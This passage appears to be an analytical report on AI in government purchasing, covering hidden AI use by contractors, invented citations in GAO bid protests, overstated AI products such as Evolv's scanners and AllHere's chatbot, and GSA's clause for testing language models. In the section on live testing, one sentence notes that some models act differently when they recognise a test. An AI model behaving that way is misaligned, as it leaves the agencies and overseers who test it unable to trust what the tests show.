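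One response is to ask every bidder whether it uses AI. If nearly all of them say yes, none loses out to another for saying so. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, told The Canadian Press that governments should assume consultancies use AI, and should expect better reports from them because the tools save time and money. Requiring every bidder to disclose would not necessarily restore trust, because compulsory disclosure still lowered it in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. The requirement also removes an honest firm's disadvantage only if its rivals are honest. As long as officials remain wary of AI, a firm gains more by falsely denying that it uses AI when all its rivals have disclosed their use.

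The UK tries to protect honest bidders in another way, by advising buyers not to score the answers to its example questions or consider them when assessing a bid. But a buyer that ignored an answer when it chose the winner will struggle to show that a lie in that answer led it to sign the contract. It would have a better legal case if it had used the answer for something else, such as deciding which bids needed closer checks, which the guidance allows.

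Buyers can deter concealment more directly by catching more of the firms that do it. In the example, concealment stops being profitable once the chance of exposure passes about 8.3%. If an inspection uncovers hidden AI use half the time, the buyer has to inspect about one contract in six to reach that rate. Inspectors would do best to ask for drafts, version histories and tool logs, because AI-detection software both misses AI-written text and flags human writing. Newfoundland and Labrador has reserved a right to audit vendors' use of AI. California tells its contract managers to monitor continuously for unreported AI and fabricated content, though many of them will have little time to do so.

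Even with inspections, the firms caught hiding their use of AI will mostly be careless ones. An invented citation is strong evidence of hidden use, but a firm that checks every line of a model's output leaves little for an outsider to notice. That is tolerable if the buyer cares only about accuracy, because the firms that escape detection delivered sound work. It is a poor result for a buyer worried about confidential data, since an accurate report may still have passed through a system the buyer would have banned.

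### AI in ordinary office software

Word processors, search engines and email programs now include AI features, so almost any contractor could truthfully answer "Yes" when asked whether it uses AI at all. Suppose that 90 of 100 bidders use AI somewhere in their work, and that nine of those would deliver AI output unchecked. An official who picks a bidder at random has a 9% chance of picking one of the nine. Among the bidders that answer "Yes", the chance is 10%, so asking the question barely helps the official identify unverified AI use.

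Buyers can exempt trivial uses. Oregon's draft policy for its own agencies, the *Responsible AI Usage Packet for agency comment*, excludes basic features in common products, such as predictive text. This exemption is already hard to apply, because a word processor with predictive text may also be able to write whole chapters. California's materiality test is based on what the AI does, not which product contains it, but it relies on the contractor's judgement.

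A list of tasks would be more informative. The buyer could ask whether AI will draft text, find or format sources, analyse data or write code, and who will check each kind of output. Deloitte would have had to list the citation work. But a false "No" to the broad question is easy to prove, because a single chat log is enough and nobody has to argue about whether the use was material.

California may start asking contractors about their safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies seeking state business would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards. A certificate that a policy exists is weaker evidence than a record of the checks on a particular report, because a company can break its own policy, as Deloitte did with its policy on telling clients about AI.

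## Invented citations in US bid protests: warnings, then dismissal

Contractors also submit unchecked AI output to the government when they dispute who should win a contract. In the United States, a company that loses a competition, or believes the terms shut it out, can file a bid protest, usually by asking GAO to review the purchase, which it can do without a lawyer. The agency often has to pause the purchase until GAO rules, and GAO must rule within 100 days. GAO reports that it met this deadline for every protest in fiscal year 2026.

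Protesters cite earlier GAO decisions to support their arguments, and a language model may invent some of those citations. GAO can easily identify invented decisions because it wrote the real ones and gave each a file number. It first warned a protester about invented citations in May 2025, in a protest by Raven Investigations & Security Consulting. According to LexBlog, GAO wrote that filing AI-drafted text without reviewing it "wastes the time of all parties and GAO", but decided against a sanction.

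### Two warnings to Oready

On 9 May 2025 Oready, a small business in Las Vegas, protested the terms of a federal Bureau of Indian Education contract to supply a school counsellor in South Dakota. It argued that the requirements for named staff restricted competition. The bureau agreed to reconsider the terms, so GAO dismissed the protest on 5 June without deciding it. The bureau's lawyer had noticed that three of Oready's citations to GAO decisions were inaccurate or fictitious. GAO warned the company that citing non-existent decisions in future protests could lead to sanctions.

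Fifteen days later Oready filed two more protests, one over a speech therapist in Wyoming and the other over an occupational therapist in Arizona. Before the end of June it filed a third, over a school psychologist, and challenged the revised terms for the counsellor.

GAO closed the new counsellor case first, on 13 August, in *Oready, LLC* (2025). When GAO asked about five faulty citations, Oready replied that its "small, non-attorney team" had done the research under tight deadlines and without subscription databases, and blamed "manual mismatches in secondary summaries". GAO publishes its decisions on its own website, so the missing databases are a poor excuse. GAO wrote that the errors looked like AI output that nobody had properly verified, and warned Oready a second time. It imposed no sanction because the bureau had again agreed to change its terms, which left no dispute to decide.

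### Three kinds of false citation

GAO was already examining the other three protests. On 30 July it had asked Oready to explain its citations, and the company answered with comments on 15 of them. In its decision of 25 September, also titled *Oready, LLC* (2025), GAO sorted the false citations into three groups:

1. Some decisions did not exist at all. Oready cited "Trailboss Enterprises, Inc., B-417212.2", but GAO had never used that file number. The company called this a typographic error.
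2. Others combined one company's name with another company's file number. Oready cited JRS Staffing Services, a real protester, for a rule against judging bids on unstated criteria. The file number belonged to a case about a bid allegedly below cost. Asked to explain, Oready insisted that the decision supported its point.
3. The remaining decisions were real, but Oready had their contents wrong. It wrote that GAO had upheld a protest by Kathpal Technologies over letters of intent. GAO had in fact denied that protest, which was about past performance and did not mention letters of intent. Oready conceded that the citation was "erroneous".

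A search for the name and number exposes invented and mixed-up decisions within minutes, but someone has to open a real decision to find out that it has nothing to do with letters of intent. Oready told GAO that it had "verified all references against GAO's database", but this is hard to believe because it cited file numbers that GAO never issued.

### Dismissal for failing to verify

Oready again blamed clerical errors and said its staff had done all the research manually. It also pointed out that GAO had not sanctioned Raven. GAO found these explanations hard to believe and dismissed all three protests as an abuse of its process, without ruling on whether the bureau's staffing requirements were unfair.

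GAO wrote that its ruling rested on Oready's repeated use of non-existent decisions "without verifying their correctness", and that there is nothing inherently wrong with using AI competently. It therefore did not have to establish whether Oready had used AI. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than a disclosure clause, because GAO needs no chat logs and a protester gains nothing by denying that it used a language model.

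When Oready filed the three protests, it had received only the June warning. GAO issued the second warning after finding the new batch of false citations, and relied mainly on the first when it explained the sanction. Oready had therefore submitted false citations again within three weeks of an explicit warning that addressed it by name.

In the September decision, GAO dismissed the protest but announced no fine, no ban on future protests and no referral for exclusion from contracts, which other officials decide separately. GAO had been tougher in 2016, when it barred Latvian Connection, a company that filed protests in large numbers, from protesting for a year. GAO cited that case in the Oready decision as authority for its power to sanction, but did not impose a similar ban.

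### Seventeen decisions and one sanction

Washington Technology's *Think AI can write your company's bid protest?* lists nine GAO decisions from May to September 2025 that involved invented material, three of them about Oready. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* adds two more from November and December.

At least six GAO decisions followed in the first seven months of 2026: *Bramstedt Surgical Inc* (2026), *Life Together Coaching, LLC* (2026), the rejection of a protest by the joint venture CVTEK, *Mission Critical Project Services, Inc* (2026), *OS-DB-JV-2, LLC* (2026) and *The JAAW Group, LLC* (2026). In all six, GAO warned the protester but imposed no sanction.

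| Date (2026) | Protester | Lawyer? | What the protester told GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Bramstedt Surgical | Yes | Withdrew the citations without explaining where they came from |
| 28 January | Life Together Coaching | No | No explanation recorded |
| 12 February | CVTEK | Yes | A lawyer had used an AI research tool and missed some errors |
| 26 March | Mission Critical Project Services | No | Sent GAO cases that did not match its citations |
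| 16 June | OS-DB-JV-2 | Yes | Research software had introduced the errors |
| 31 July | The JAAW Group | No | Had not checked enough before filing |

That makes at least 17 decisions about 15 companies, and one sanction. The true number of protests with invented citations is probably higher, because most protests end without a published decision.

The June decision shows why GAO so often stops at a warning. OS-DB-JV-2 had lost its chance at a contract to clean veterans' clinics in Puerto Rico because it left a required certificate out of its bid. Bloomberg Law's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026) put the contract's value at up to $50 million. The agency's lawyers could not find four of the GAO decisions cited in the protest, and OS-DB-JV-2's lawyer apologised. GAO denied the protest because of the missing certificate, and wrote that it would not use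 its power to sanction because it had already denied the protest.

The Court of Federal Claims, which hears bid protests and money claims against the government, has taken a similar approach. It raised the problem before GAO did, in the March 2025 case Sanders v. United States. That year it warned five litigants, all without lawyers, and sanctioned none of them. Two had cited the same imaginary case, Tucker v. United States. The court suggested that both AI programs had taken the name from the Tucker Act, the statute that gives the court its jurisdiction.

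The boards that hear disputes over existing contracts have sometimes gone further. In October 2025 the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals threw out a construction company's reply brief because more than 70% of its citations were inaccurate, and refused to accept a corrected one. The law firm that wrote the brief had admitted using AI and said it had safeguards, but the board called them "woefully insufficient". In February 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals formally admonished a party that had cited non-existent authorities and quoted invented testimony, according to Moore and Hudson in *You Can't Spell Sanction without "A" and "I"*.

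The most costly ruling came in August 2026, in the possible forgery case that Robles reported. The appeals board dismissed a $4.23 million claim by the contractor, Venergy, over manipulated financial documents, but let the company continue its appeal against the termination of its contract. Robles writes that Venergy had not investigated who altered the documents. The board was punishing falsified evidence, so the case does not show that a contractor would lose millions over unchecked citations.

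### Why new cases kept coming

For invented citations, the chance of detection (p in the deterrence condition) is close to 1 whenever somebody looks them up, and both GAO and the agency's lawyers have reason to do so. Detection is still not perfect. In August 2025 the Civilian Board dismissed a small claim by Oready as premature without mentioning any false citations. Burr & Forman obtained the file under freedom-of-information law and found that two of the three cases cited in the claim were fictitious.

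Mild penalties are part of the explanation. None of the 15 companies lost a protest for its first known offence. Dismissal is little threat to a protester whose case is already hopeless, and GAO habitually skips the sanction when a protest fails anyway. Candour made no difference either. Bramstedt did not answer GAO's question about the source of its errors and received much the same warning as CVTEK, whose lawyers explained what had happened. Oready evidently knew of this leniency, since it cited the Raven decision in its own defence.

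But the gain from skipping the check, g, is also tiny. If a protest cites ten decisions and an employee takes five minutes to look up each one, the check costs about $50 in total. A protest with a 5% chance of winning work that would bring $40,000 in profit is worth $2,000, so a 2.5% risk of dismissal is enough to justify the check. Even with no risk of a sanction, the company would want to know whether its argument had real support, because GAO will give an invented decision no weight. A company that understood this would rarely file unchecked citations, so mild penalties cannot fully explain why companies file them.

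Many of the filers had probably never seen a warning. Oready is the only company that appears more than once among the 17 decisions. Burr & Forman counted 20 decisions across all the procurement tribunals in 2025 that showed signs of AI misuse, and in 19 of them the filer had no lawyer. Some of the contracts were too small to justify legal fees. Life Together Coaching, for example, was disputing an award of $31,350. Such a company has little reason to read GAO's decisions until it has a dispute, and it may then ask a language model to summarise them. The other 14 companies may have learned from their warnings, or they may not have protested again.

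This explanation fits 2026 less well. Lawyers represented three of the six protesters that year, and by then law firms and the trade press had widely publicised the Oready case. Lawyers also have more to lose, since courts have fined some and referred others for professional discipline for citing invented cases.

Ignorance of AI's errors does not explain every case either. CVTEK's lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and may have trusted it more than a general chatbot. But he knew the tool had made mistakes, because he noticed some irregularities and tried to correct them. He then filed the protest with other errors still in it. Ignorance is an even weaker excuse for Oready after June 2025, whether or not it used AI, because GAO had told it that its citations were unreliable.

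For most first-time filers, the most likely cause is that they did not know how often language models invent decisions, and nobody told them before they filed. Heavier penalties would come too late to prevent their mistakes, but are more likely to deter repeat offenders and lawyers, who have already been warned.

The number of cases cannot show how well the warnings worked, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Burr & Forman expected 2026 to be much worse than 2025. The number of known GAO decisions fell from 11 in the last eight months of 2025 to six in the first seven months of 2026, but the later figure is not from a systematic count, so the fall may not be real.

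Oready kept protesting after the sanction. Burr & Forman counted 15 GAO protests by the company within eight months, several of them after the September dismissal. In May 2026 it filed three more, over therapy services, and GAO dismissed them because they were late. PubKGroup's account of that ruling, *Despite Protester's Creative Procedural Arguments, GAO Finds Protests Were Submitted Too Late*, mentions no invented citations. This is only weak evidence that Oready had improved, because GAO sometimes discusses citations in a footnote, as it did for Life Together Coaching and Mission Critical, and a short summary could easily omit those remarks.

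Burr & Forman propose that every filer disclose any use of generative AI and certify that someone has verified the facts and citations. This would warn first-time protesters before they file. GAO already asks for copies of cited decisions once it becomes suspicious, and it could ask for them with every protest. A protester who had to attach the Trailboss decision would have discovered that it did not exist. The requirement would do less to prevent the misuse of real decisions like Kathpal, which Oready could have attached without reading.

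## AI products that did less than public buyers were told

Exaggerated claims about a product are harder to expose than invented citations, because the buyer has to measure what the product does. In the two best-documented American cases, Evolv Technologies and AllHere Education, federal officials brought the main legal actions, and no school is known to have recovered money it had already paid.

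### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes the Express, a walk-through scanner for building entrances. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Evolv advertised that AI let the scanner tell weapons from harmless items. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 had the scanners.

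On 26 November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Evolv for deceptive marketing. The FTC alleged that Evolv had told customers the Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings without anyone emptying their pockets, work faster and more accurately than a metal detector, and cut labour costs by 70%.

Schools had a different experience, according to the complaint. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Laptops, binders and water bottles could all set it off. Almost any detector can catch more knives if its users tolerate more false alarms, so the valuable part of Evolv's pitch was the claim that the Express could avoid both missed weapons and false alarms.

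In 2023 Evolv added a more sensitive setting to detect more knives. It warned schools that the scanners would still miss some knives and give more false alarms, and that schools might need more staff. It also suggested using conveyor belts to divert harmless items. In the FTC's view, this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

### A right to cancel, without a refund

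Evolv settled, and a federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December. The terms are in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Schools and school districts could cancel if they had signed a contract between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, unless they had done any of the following:

- tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying them
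- bought 15 or more units
- bought and installed additional units more than 45 days after the first ones went into use

The order gave Evolv seven days to email each eligible customer a notice in prescribed wording, with a link to a one-step cancellation form and no other message. Each school then had 60 days to decide whether to cancel. It could end the contract at once or at a convenient time, such as the end of a term. It would owe nothing for the period after the contract ended, but it still had to pay fees already due, and the order gave it no refund.

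Suppose a school signed a four-year contract starting in July 2022, paid in equal monthly instalments, and cancelled at the end of January 2025. It would have paid for 31 of the 48 months and saved about 35% of the price.

The legal basis of the case probably explains the lack of refunds. The FTC sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that courts cannot order companies to return money under that section. Evolv could still have agreed to pay, but the settlement included neither refunds nor a fine. The commissioners disagreed even about the right to cancel. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but not that part of the order.

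The FTC did not explain the three exceptions in the order. It probably reasoned that a school that had tried the scanners, or had bought more of them, knew what it was buying. That reasoning fits false alarms, which staff notice every day, better than missed weapons, because staff would not know about a knife that passed through undetected unless they had planted it as a test. A school that ran an ordinary 30-day trial therefore lost its right to cancel without a good chance to check Evolv's most important claim.

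The FTC's order permanently bars Evolv from making advertising claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or its use of AI unless it already has evidence that experts in the field would accept. The FTC can enforce the order by showing that Evolv lacked this evidence when it made a claim, without proving that the claim was false.

Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has decided whether its advertising was deceptive.

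### The New York subway trial

In the summer of 2024 New York's police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. Mayor Eric Adams had high hopes for the technology, and told reporters that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect a gun, according to CBS News. The police published their results two months after the trial ended, following repeated requests from the magazine City & State (2024):

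| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 (4.3% of scans) |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |

The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the trial, called it "objectively a failure". The false alarms look like a serious problem for a transit system. They outnumbered the knives by almost ten to one, and at the same rate, a station with 10,000 riders a day would have about 430 needless stops.

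Finding no guns is much weaker evidence. If one rider in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have a 58% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The police also could not know how many weapons the scanners missed. Their statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the machines needed and how many riders refused, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Without those figures, nobody could use the trial to check Evolv's claims about speed and labour.

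In October 2024 the police said they had not signed a contract with Evolv. Evolv's chief financial officer had signed the FTC settlement on 23 September, but the FTC did not announce it until late November.

### Evolv since the order

Many Evolv customers stayed. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes one who planned to keep the scanners and hoped to buy more. Evolv appointed a new chief executive soon after the settlement. In the second quarter of 2026, it gained 70 customers, some of them in education, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

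The Department of Homeland Security has also given Evolv a form of approval. In June 2026 it designated the company's bag scanner as an anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). The Express already had this status, which limits the seller's liability if a terrorist attack occurs. The designation does not contradict the FTC's case, because a scanner can be useful against terrorism and still fall short of its advertising. But there is little sign that public bodies treat Evolv as an unreliable supplier, and none appears to have excluded it.

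Evolv therefore kept everything that schools had already paid, and both the refund r and the extra damages d in the deterrence condition were zero. The lost future business v is unknown.

### AllHere's chatbot for Los Angeles

AllHere, a Boston startup, was best known for automated messages that encouraged students to attend school. In 2023 it beat two other bidders for a contract to build a chatbot called Ed for the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest school district in the United States. The contract was worth $6.2 million, and the company had little or no experience with AI, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026).

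The boldest public claims about Ed came from the buyer. The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024) recounts that at the launch on 20 March 2024, superintendent Alberto Carvalho said no other technology could do what Ed would, and added, "We know it will succeed." He also said that 55,000 students in 101 schools would have access immediately. Only a small number of schools ended up trying it, each with a sample of students and parents.

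It is less clear what AllHere promised in its bid. Journalists at The 74, a news site, requested the bid files in September 2024, and seventeen months later the district wrote back to ask whether they still wanted the documents.

In June 2024 AllHere ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district switched the chatbot off on 14 June, less than three months after launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024). LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails* explains that AllHere no longer had the staff to supervise the chatbot. The company filed for bankruptcy in September.

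The district had paid AllHere about $3 million. For a long time, its officials maintained that it had suffered no financial harm, because AllHere had delivered specific products and services for that money. AllHere never delivered other services in the contract, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*. *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the district put the cost of the failure at about $3 million so far. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. The district's best protection was that it had not yet paid the other half of the price.

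### Who AllHere is accused of deceiving

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that in 2021 she told potential investors AllHere had earned $3.7 million in revenue the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. She allegedly listed the New York City and Atlanta school systems as customers, though AllHere had no contract with either, and obtained nearly $10 million from investors. AllHere's investors and its outside accountant discovered the discrepancy by accident.

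Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The court postponed three conferences in 2025 so the two sides could discuss resolving the case. Keierleber and Moore found no activity in the court file between late September 2025 and March 2026, and there was no report of a verdict or plea deal by June.

Prosecutors accuse Smith-Griffin of lying to investors about revenue, cash and customers, but not of lying to Los Angeles about what Ed could do. A conviction would therefore not establish that AllHere misled the district. The district might have its own fraud claim if AllHere showed it the same false list of customers, but there is no public evidence that it did. A senior district official did say that the district was not alone in being fooled, and pointed to favourable press coverage of AllHere and its founder, but such coverage is poor evidence that a company can build a chatbot.

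A separate federal investigation concerns Carvalho's dealings with one or more contractors. In February 2026 the FBI searched his home and office, and the home of Debra Kerr, a consultant and longtime associate of his. Kerr had helped AllHere sell to the district and says the company owes her a $630,000 commission. Carvalho resigned in June, and prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr by then. He denies wrongdoing and says he had no part in choosing AllHere. Evidence of favouritism would help explain why the district chose AllHere, but it would not establish whether the company lied about its product.

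### The one exclusion

Miami-Dade County's school district had a smaller AllHere contract, worth about $1.8 million over three years, for a system to message students and families. The system worked, and more than 3,000 people were using it. On 18 June 2024 the district learned that AllHere had furloughed its entire staff. The district blocked the company as a vendor three days later and sent a notice of default a week after that.

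At a hearing in September, a committee quickly voted to debar AllHere for three years. The School Board of Miami-Dade County's *Debarment of AllHere Education, Inc* (2024) gives the company's abandonment of its contract as the reason and does not mention false claims. The board approved the debarment on 20 November, as its *Excerpts from Unofficial Minutes of November 20, 2024, School Board Meeting* (2024) show.

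The debarment had almost no practical effect because AllHere was already in liquidation and had no future contracts to lose. The board's policy allows it to debar people as well as companies, but the decision names only AllHere, so it would not stop the people who ran AllHere from bidding through a new company.

Miami-Dade saved about $200,000 by withholding the final payment. It had already paid $1.6 million, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. The district therefore paid 89% of the price for two-thirds of the contract term.

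### A false gun alert in Maryland

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert software that searches camera images for guns. At Kenwood High School it mistook a bag of chips for a firearm, and armed police responded. Eberhart (2026) reported in November, in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, that four students have sued Omnilert as well as county and school officials.

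One false alarm does not prove that Omnilert overstated what its detector could do, since a vendor can honestly sell a detector that sometimes errs. But the lawsuit makes it awkward for officials to argue that Omnilert misled them about the detector's accuracy, because that argument may help the students show that the county relied on a faulty product.

| Case | Who exposed the problem | How quickly | What the buyer recovered or kept | Exclusion |
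|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, schools | School staff, then the FTC | FTC sued 25 months after the stabbing | Some could cancel, with no refund | None known |
| Evolv, New York subway | Police trial | Results two months after a 30-day trial | No contract signed at that point | None known |
| AllHere, Los Angeles | The company's collapse | Under three months after launch | About half the price, still unpaid | None known |
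| AllHere, Miami-Dade | The company's own email | Vendor blocked within three days | Final payment of about $200,000 | Three years |
| Omnilert, Baltimore County | The police response | Same incident | Nothing known | None known |

### Why the buyers did so little

These cases partly support the idea that consumer and securities enforcers act where public buyers do not. The FTC challenged Evolv's claims while schools kept paying, and prosecutors acted for AllHere's investors. But Miami-Dade acted within days, long before the prosecutors did. Its case was easy because AllHere had no staff and had plainly stopped performing, whereas the schools that bought from Evolv would have had to prove that a working scanner was worse than advertised.

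The sample is also biased, because the FTC publicises its cases, while schools that negotiate a discount or let a contract expire rarely make the news. The federal cases did little for the buyers' finances. The FTC enabled some schools to avoid future payments, and the charges against Smith-Griffin concern money that investors lost.

Weak contract terms are one likely reason the buyers did not act. Evolv's contracts generally locked customers in for several years. If the contracts had guaranteed a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate, a school could have tested the scanners and cancelled for breach if they fell short. Schools needed the FTC to let them out, which suggests that many had no such term. The Los Angeles school district said that AllHere delivered what the district had paid for, but students still had no working chatbot.

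Litigation would also have cost too much. A school that still owed Evolv $100,000 would do better to keep paying than to spend $150,000 on lawyers and expert testing to escape the contract, even if it were certain to win. Fifty such schools would together have $5 million at stake, easily enough to justify one lawsuit, and the FTC in effect brought that lawsuit for them. The difficulty with AllHere was collecting the money. If Los Angeles had an even chance of winning back its $3 million, and the bankrupt company could pay five cents on the dollar, the claim would be worth $75,000 before legal fees.

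Cost does not explain everything, because the Los Angeles school district does sue over technology contracts. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme* that in May 2026 the district was trying to recover $22 million in a case where it accuses a former manager of taking $3 million in kickbacks. The district can present itself as the victim of a corrupt employee in that case, but if it sued over Ed, it would have to explain why its superintendent had promised the public that the chatbot would succeed.

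The officials' conduct is consistent with embarrassment, though that is hard to prove. New York's police released the subway results late and left out much of what mattered. The Los Angeles district's spokesman refused to answer questions about Ed's performance. In July 2024 Carvalho promised that a task force would find out within about three months what had gone wrong, but by March 2026 it had published nothing. The district's inspector general also opened an investigation, but did not mention AllHere in the annual reports for 2024 or 2025. A former AllHere manager had warned the district, the inspector general and state officials that Ed mishandled student data, and says none of them replied, according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*. The district said in 2026 it could not comment during the federal investigation, but that does not explain why the task force missed its deadline in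 2024.

Some of Evolv's customers may have been satisfied. A principal may believe that any visible scanner discourages students from bringing weapons, and may not care whether it outperforms a metal detector. A school with that view has no reason to cancel and would struggle to show that the false claims led it to buy. Students have more reason to care how many knives the scanner misses, but the FTC's order gave only the schools the right to cancel.

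## Testing and audit rights, and the US contract clause for language models

Schools could test their Evolv scanners whenever they liked, but many probably had no agreed standard to test them against. Buyers of AI software need both a standard and access for testing. Access is often harder for them to get than it was for the schools, because the software usually runs on the vendor's computers and the vendor can change it overnight.

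### Records, trials and live tests

Some audit rights cover only records, such as the vendor's test results, the data behind them and logs of what the system did. In the invented case of the benefit-fraud detector, an auditor with the test files could have found in an afternoon that the vendor had picked the 200 test cases itself and used some of them to build the system. But the vendor can hold back whatever the contract treats as a trade secret, and a reseller may not have the records, because the company that developed the model keeps them. A vendor that never tested its product has no test results to hand over, which is a good reason to doubt a figure like the 95%.

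To test a system before awarding a contract, an agency needs a working account and a set of its own cases with known answers. The vendor does not have to disclose its code, training data or model weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), because the agency only compares the system's answers with the known ones. A dishonest vendor can bring a better product to the trial than it later delivers, such as a version tuned to the agency's sample questions. The agency can guard against this by recording the model version and settings, then repeating the trial with new cases on delivery.

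Testing a live service requires the most access. The agency needs a connection through which a program can submit hundreds of questions and collect the answers, and permission to keep doing so. Even then, the vendor can decline to explain why the answers have changed over time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to test the live service because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how that service behaves. Live tests can still mislead, because some models act differently when they recognise a test.

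### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA has put the rights to see records and to test a live system into one standard contract term, clause 552.239-7001 of its purchasing rules. The clause binds a vendor only after the award, so it does not help an agency choose between bidders.

The clause grew out of White House policy. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued two memos on AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI before they use it for high-impact purposes, such as deciding who receives a benefit. M-25-22 governs purchasing and, among other things, says agencies must give vendors clear and specific requirements. Three months later President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 OMB issued a third memo, M-26-04, on putting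 those principles into contracts.

GSA published the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. It covered any AI that a contractor supplied to the government or used to perform a contract. The government could run automated tests on the live system at any time, with questions it did not have to disclose, and the contractor had to supply the testing tools. Contractors could use only American AI. They also had to license the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and could not let the system refuse a request because of the vendor's own policies.

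GSA initially allowed two weeks for comments. The day before the deadline, it extended the period to 3 April and removed the clause from Refresh 31, the next batch of changes to its Multiple Award Schedule. The Schedule is a catalogue of long-term contracts from which agencies order. The law firm Wiley described the delay in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

GSA published the second draft on 17 June in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until 3 August. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare it with the first draft in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data, dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals, and softened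 the American-only rule into a duty to "maximize the use of" models under US control. The draft also let vendors withhold trade secrets and gave them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But GSA made the requirement on truthfulness and neutrality stricter. In March a contractor had to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that its system followed the principles, and in June it had to "ensure" that it did.

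After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, a change to its rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The deviation took effect on 19 October and will remain in effect until GSA withdraws it or completes that rulemaking, for which it has announced no dates. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled the clause to be added to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November in Refresh 34, three refreshes later than it had first planned.

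| Term | March draft | June draft | Version effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI supplied to the government or used to perform the contract | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Language models the government buys, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | A duty to ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
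| Government tests | Automated, at any time, with secret questions | The same, but the government reveals its method if it penalises a vendor for bias | Automated, on the live system |
| Notice of a harmful change | 7 days after the contractor identifies it | 7 days | 7 days |
| Right to suspend use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
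| Removal costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Up to a cap that each contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

### What the final clause gives an agency

The clause now covers AI that the government buys, such as a chatbot, an agent that carries out tasks, or office software in which a language model is a material feature. It is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses language models only on its own internal systems, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause therefore doesn't cover a consultancy that drafts a report with a chatbot, unless the contracting officer specifically includes that use.

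A vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure its model to give accurate and objective answers to factual questions. If the model gets half of an agency's questions wrong, the vendor can argue that it made reasonable efforts, and the agency would have to show that the vendor's methods were at fault as well as the answers. The June wording would have made such a failure a breach. But nobody can make a language model truthful every time, so an honest vendor would have had to decline the contract or sign a promise that it expected to break. The wording would have favored careless vendors, who would have signed more readily.

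The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing. The March draft required vendors to provide the tools for this, but they now need only make "best efforts" to do so, so Zava suggests testing the connection during a pilot. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's standard licence, so a vendor could not, for instance, use its usual ban on automated queries to block the tests.

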